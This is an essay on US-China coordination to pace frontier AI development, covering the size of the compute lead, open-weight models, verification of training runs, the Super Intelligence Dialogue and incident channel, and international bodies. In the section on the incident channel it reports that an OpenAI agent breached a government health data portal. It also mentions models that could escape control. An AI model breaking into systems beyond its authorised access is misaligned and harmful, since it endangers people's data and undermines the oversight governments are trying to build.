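Anthropic has argued that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Amodei wants tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against smuggling and remote access, and better protection of model weights. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he believes these measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

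Anyone who wants to widen the American lead before slowing down faces a serious timing problem. Amodei fears a catastrophic swarm within six to 12 months, so most of the extra lead would come too late to help with that danger. Qian points out that the US could also widen the gap by advancing its own AI, including through recursive self-improvement, but pacing is supposed to restrain exactly that.

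*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes laws that would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, while the US seeks coordination with China and maintains export controls. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Pursuing coordination and export controls at the same time avoids delaying either, but China may be less willing to cooperate on safety with a country that is trying to hold it back.

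### Would any lead be large enough?

Qian argued in December 2026 that the US may never feel far enough ahead. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks this is because Americans keep finding Chinese advantages outside the benchmarks, most of which would matter little during a slowdown.

Talent is one of them. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and leading Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. (The 87 are people who had already moved to the US, so the figure leaves out researchers who never left China.)

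China generates about twice as much electricity as the US, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power can't make up for a shortage of chips.

Qian disputes the expectation that China's surveillance and large population give it better training data. Qian says that only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese and that services such as WeChat block outside crawlers, so Chinese and American developers pre-train on much the same, mostly Western, text.

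Qian's evidence shows that these advantages don't cancel the American lead, but it doesn't show that wanting a larger lead is irrational. A government that believes falling behind would be disastrous should plan for the worst plausible estimate. If the true lead could be anywhere from four to 14 months, the longest safe slowdown is about four months, even if a lead that short is unlikely. This is the strongest answer to Qian because it doesn't rely on talent, electricity or data.

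But the same answer implies that some lead would be enough. The US could announce that it would slow down by no more than the low end of the estimated range for its lead, and that it would measure the lead again every few months. Better measurement would allow more slowing without new export controls. An official who rejected this rule however large the lead was would confirm Qian's diagnosis.

### Would a smaller gap make agreement easier?

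One can also argue that a small gap helps. If both countries have models that could escape control or help terrorists, both have something to lose, and neither can be confident of winning a race. Neither side would have to accept permanent inferiority in an agreement between near-equals. The US and the Soviet Union reached their first strategic arms limitation agreements in 1972, after Soviet missile forces had roughly caught up. Falcucci doesn't discuss the size of the gap in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, but he draws on the US-Soviet talks to argue for a focus on "mutually recognised vulnerability". He thinks calling China a grave danger makes it less likely to negotiate.

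Shared risk could change each side's interests. Suppose winning the race is worth W to a country, a safe draw is worth P, and racing brings a probability r of a disaster that leaves the winner with nothing. If the other side has slowed down, racing on is worthwhile only if (1 − r) × W is greater than P. If a draw is worth 80% as much as winning, a country should keep racing when it thinks the risk is below 20% and slow down when it thinks the risk is higher. Agreement therefore depends a lot on whether both governments believe in the danger, which may matter more than the capability gap.

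Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says by contrast that a small gap complicates talks, because China is behind the US but close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A small gap also makes cheating more consequential, because a country two months behind could take the lead with a few months of secret work, while one 14 months behind would need more than a year.

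A large lead makes it easier for the US to slow down alone. With a small lead, both sides have more reason to slow down together, but they would need much better verification. The current lead of roughly half a year is too short for a long unilateral slowdown, but long enough for Beijing to see a freeze as a way of keeping China second.

### What open weights change

One company's restriction on a model may not be effective for long if another company publishes a similar one. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, came out four months after Anthropic launched the restricted Mythos Preview, and nearly matched it at developing working attacks in Anthropic's tests. Other evaluations have found larger gaps between the cyber capabilities of open-weight and closed models, so a lag of a few months is closer to the shortest than to a typical one.

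An agreement that covered only training would leave a large gap. If the US and China agreed to train nothing more capable than today's best closed models, open-weight developers could still publish models up to that level, and nobody could recall them. Inspectors can't visit everyone who has a copy and a few servers, as they can a company that trains models on 20,000 chips.

An agreement that covered only release would fail differently, because a developer could keep a very capable model to itself and use it to build the next one, which is the process Amodei fears most. Limits on publishing weights would mostly affect Chinese developers and Mistral, while limits on internal use would mostly affect the leading American companies. The Chinese government might accept an agreement that included both limits more readily than one with either alone.

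Limits on release would have drawbacks. Kumari cites reports that companies including DoorDash, Airbnb and Siemens are experimenting with Chinese models, and that GLM-5.2 and two older Kimi models can handle about 75% of the engineering tasks on one measurement platform at a fifth of the cost of American models. Published weights also help with verification, because any country's institute can test them without the developer's permission. If an agreement pushed Chinese developers to close their models, outsiders would find it harder to test what those models can do.

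An agreement should probably limit the most dangerous capabilities rather than open weights in general. Z.ai and Concordia AI have proposed stricter danger thresholds for open-weight models, and negotiators could start from those.

### Who would have to take part

An agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the world's computing power. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at about 5%. But which organisations matter depends on what the agreement limits. According to Kumari's summary, Amodei sees a range of possible agreements, from narrow to broad. The table shows what some of them would require.

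| What the agreement does | Who would have to take part | Most useful checks |
|---|---|---|
| Bans certain dangerous uses | Governments and their armed forces | Intelligence and reports of incidents |
| Requires tests for severe risks | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI; DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Xiaomi and MiniMax; Mistral | Shared tests that another country's institute repeats |
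| Limits the speed of recursive self-improvement | The developers with the strongest internal models | Evaluators inside the companies and records of chip use |
| Limits overall progress | All these developers, plus chipmakers and data-centre owners | Chip counts, inspections and electricity use |

A ban on dangerous uses is the easiest kind of agreement to reach but the hardest to enforce. The Korea Times notes that the US and China promised in November 2024 to keep AI from making nuclear decisions. The promise did not include inspections. A limit on overall AI progress would need many more participants. Nvidia and Huawei would have to account for their chips, and countries that host large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia, would have to admit inspectors so that developers could not avoid the limit by moving their training there.

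The list of developers would also need regular updates to include newcomers such as Meituan.

### How to check compliance

Amodei thinks an agreement with China needs either strong verification or a scope narrow enough that a violation wouldn't give one side an overwhelming military advantage. He considers a broad limit on the rate of development much harder to achieve because the incentive to cheat could be enormous.

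Large training runs are hard to hide completely. A run of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, would require about 18,000 Nvidia H100s running for six months at 35% utilisation. With cooling, they would use roughly 25 megawatts. Satellite images and electricity records could reveal such a site, but they wouldn't be enough to tell whether it was training a model or running one for customers.

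Records from the chips could help with that. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed a scheme in 2023 that works roughly like this:

1. Chips occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model they are training.
2. The developer keeps a record of the data and settings it used.
3. Inspectors choose some of the saved fingerprints and repeat that part of the training on hardware they trust.
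4. If the results don't match, the developer's record is incomplete or false.

The scheme requires inspectors to know where the chips are, so smuggled chips and undisclosed production would weaken it. A full count of Huawei's chips would also be politically sensitive in China.

Verification is becoming even harder because developers are changing how they train models. Qian reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and will take 55% by late 2026, while pre-training will fall from 67% to 7%. A rule that counted only pre-training would then miss most of the compute. Much of reinforcement learning consists of generating answers, which looks a lot like serving customers and can be spread over several sites.

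Evaluators inside a company could see the difference. Amodei says they can check practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. It is hard to imagine Beijing admitting American evaluators to DeepSeek, or Washington admitting Chinese ones to OpenAI. Each country could use its own evaluators under a common method, but then each would have to trust the other's government.

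Both countries would need to develop these tools before an agreement could use them. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, and that national AI institutes build the technical capacity together. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help make this kind of pacing possible. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) makes a similar case to the general public and argues that a unilateral slowdown wouldn't work.

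### The US–China dialogue

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). InfoCom, a Greek technology site, reported that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and didn't define which incidents it would cover or what information the two sides would share.

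It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place as a separate session. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that month that the United States and China had begun the work by establishing the dialogue. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release. UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* reports that Trump and Xi were to advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen. They met there, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this agreement. The leaders' conversation shows interest at the top, but it was not a working session between officials who know the subject.

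The incident channel could still be useful. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use it. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal, so the danger crosses borders. Triolo added that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other.

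Crises have sometimes disrupted earlier channels between the United States and China. Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and contacts through it stayed limited after the two countries agreed to restore it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Defence officials held a first meeting on crisis communication on 2–3 November 2026, separately from the AI dialogue.

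Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what anyone may train or release. McGuire thinks the September results may be close to the most the current relationship can support. Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

### Other international bodies

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed, in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes the organization as a way to shape AI governance outside the United Nations. That is in tension with Beijing's position that the UN should have the central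 role, which its Foreign Ministry repeated when it welcomed AI dialogue with the United States, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

The organisation could help poorer countries to use AI, and Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years. Without the United States, it can't control how fast frontier AI advances, and Xinhua's account of the organisation's aims mentions no power to inspect or test models.

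Washington has pressed countries to choose American technology. In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to export packages of American chips, models and software. Access to the best chips also comes with conditions. G42, for example, agreed to remove Huawei equipment. Indonesia is in an awkward position because it helped found the Shanghai organisation, but most advanced chips going to its data centres need an American licence. This pressure may reduce Huawei's reach, but it makes a single worldwide agreement harder, since countries in rival technology blocs may not trust the same inspectors.

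Government testing institutes also have an international network, founded in November 2024 by Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Its members have run joint tests, and the British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3 together. The network is a good place to develop methods that several countries accept. China wasn't a founding member, so the network's results alone would be unlikely to convince the Chinese government.

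### Chinese replies to pacing

The known Chinese reaction to Amodei's essay has been hostile. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and exclude it from global governance. Alberto also attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi, which would need a first-hand source to confirm it. Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators.

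It is unclear whether any Chinese company has answered the call directly. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's removal of cyber data from K3.1 Pro's training show that some are willing to make small sacrifices for safety, but neither company has agreed to slow down together with its rivals. The most convincing reply would be for a leading Chinese developer to give independent evaluators access to its training process and let them publish their findings, even if its government wasn't ready to sign anything.
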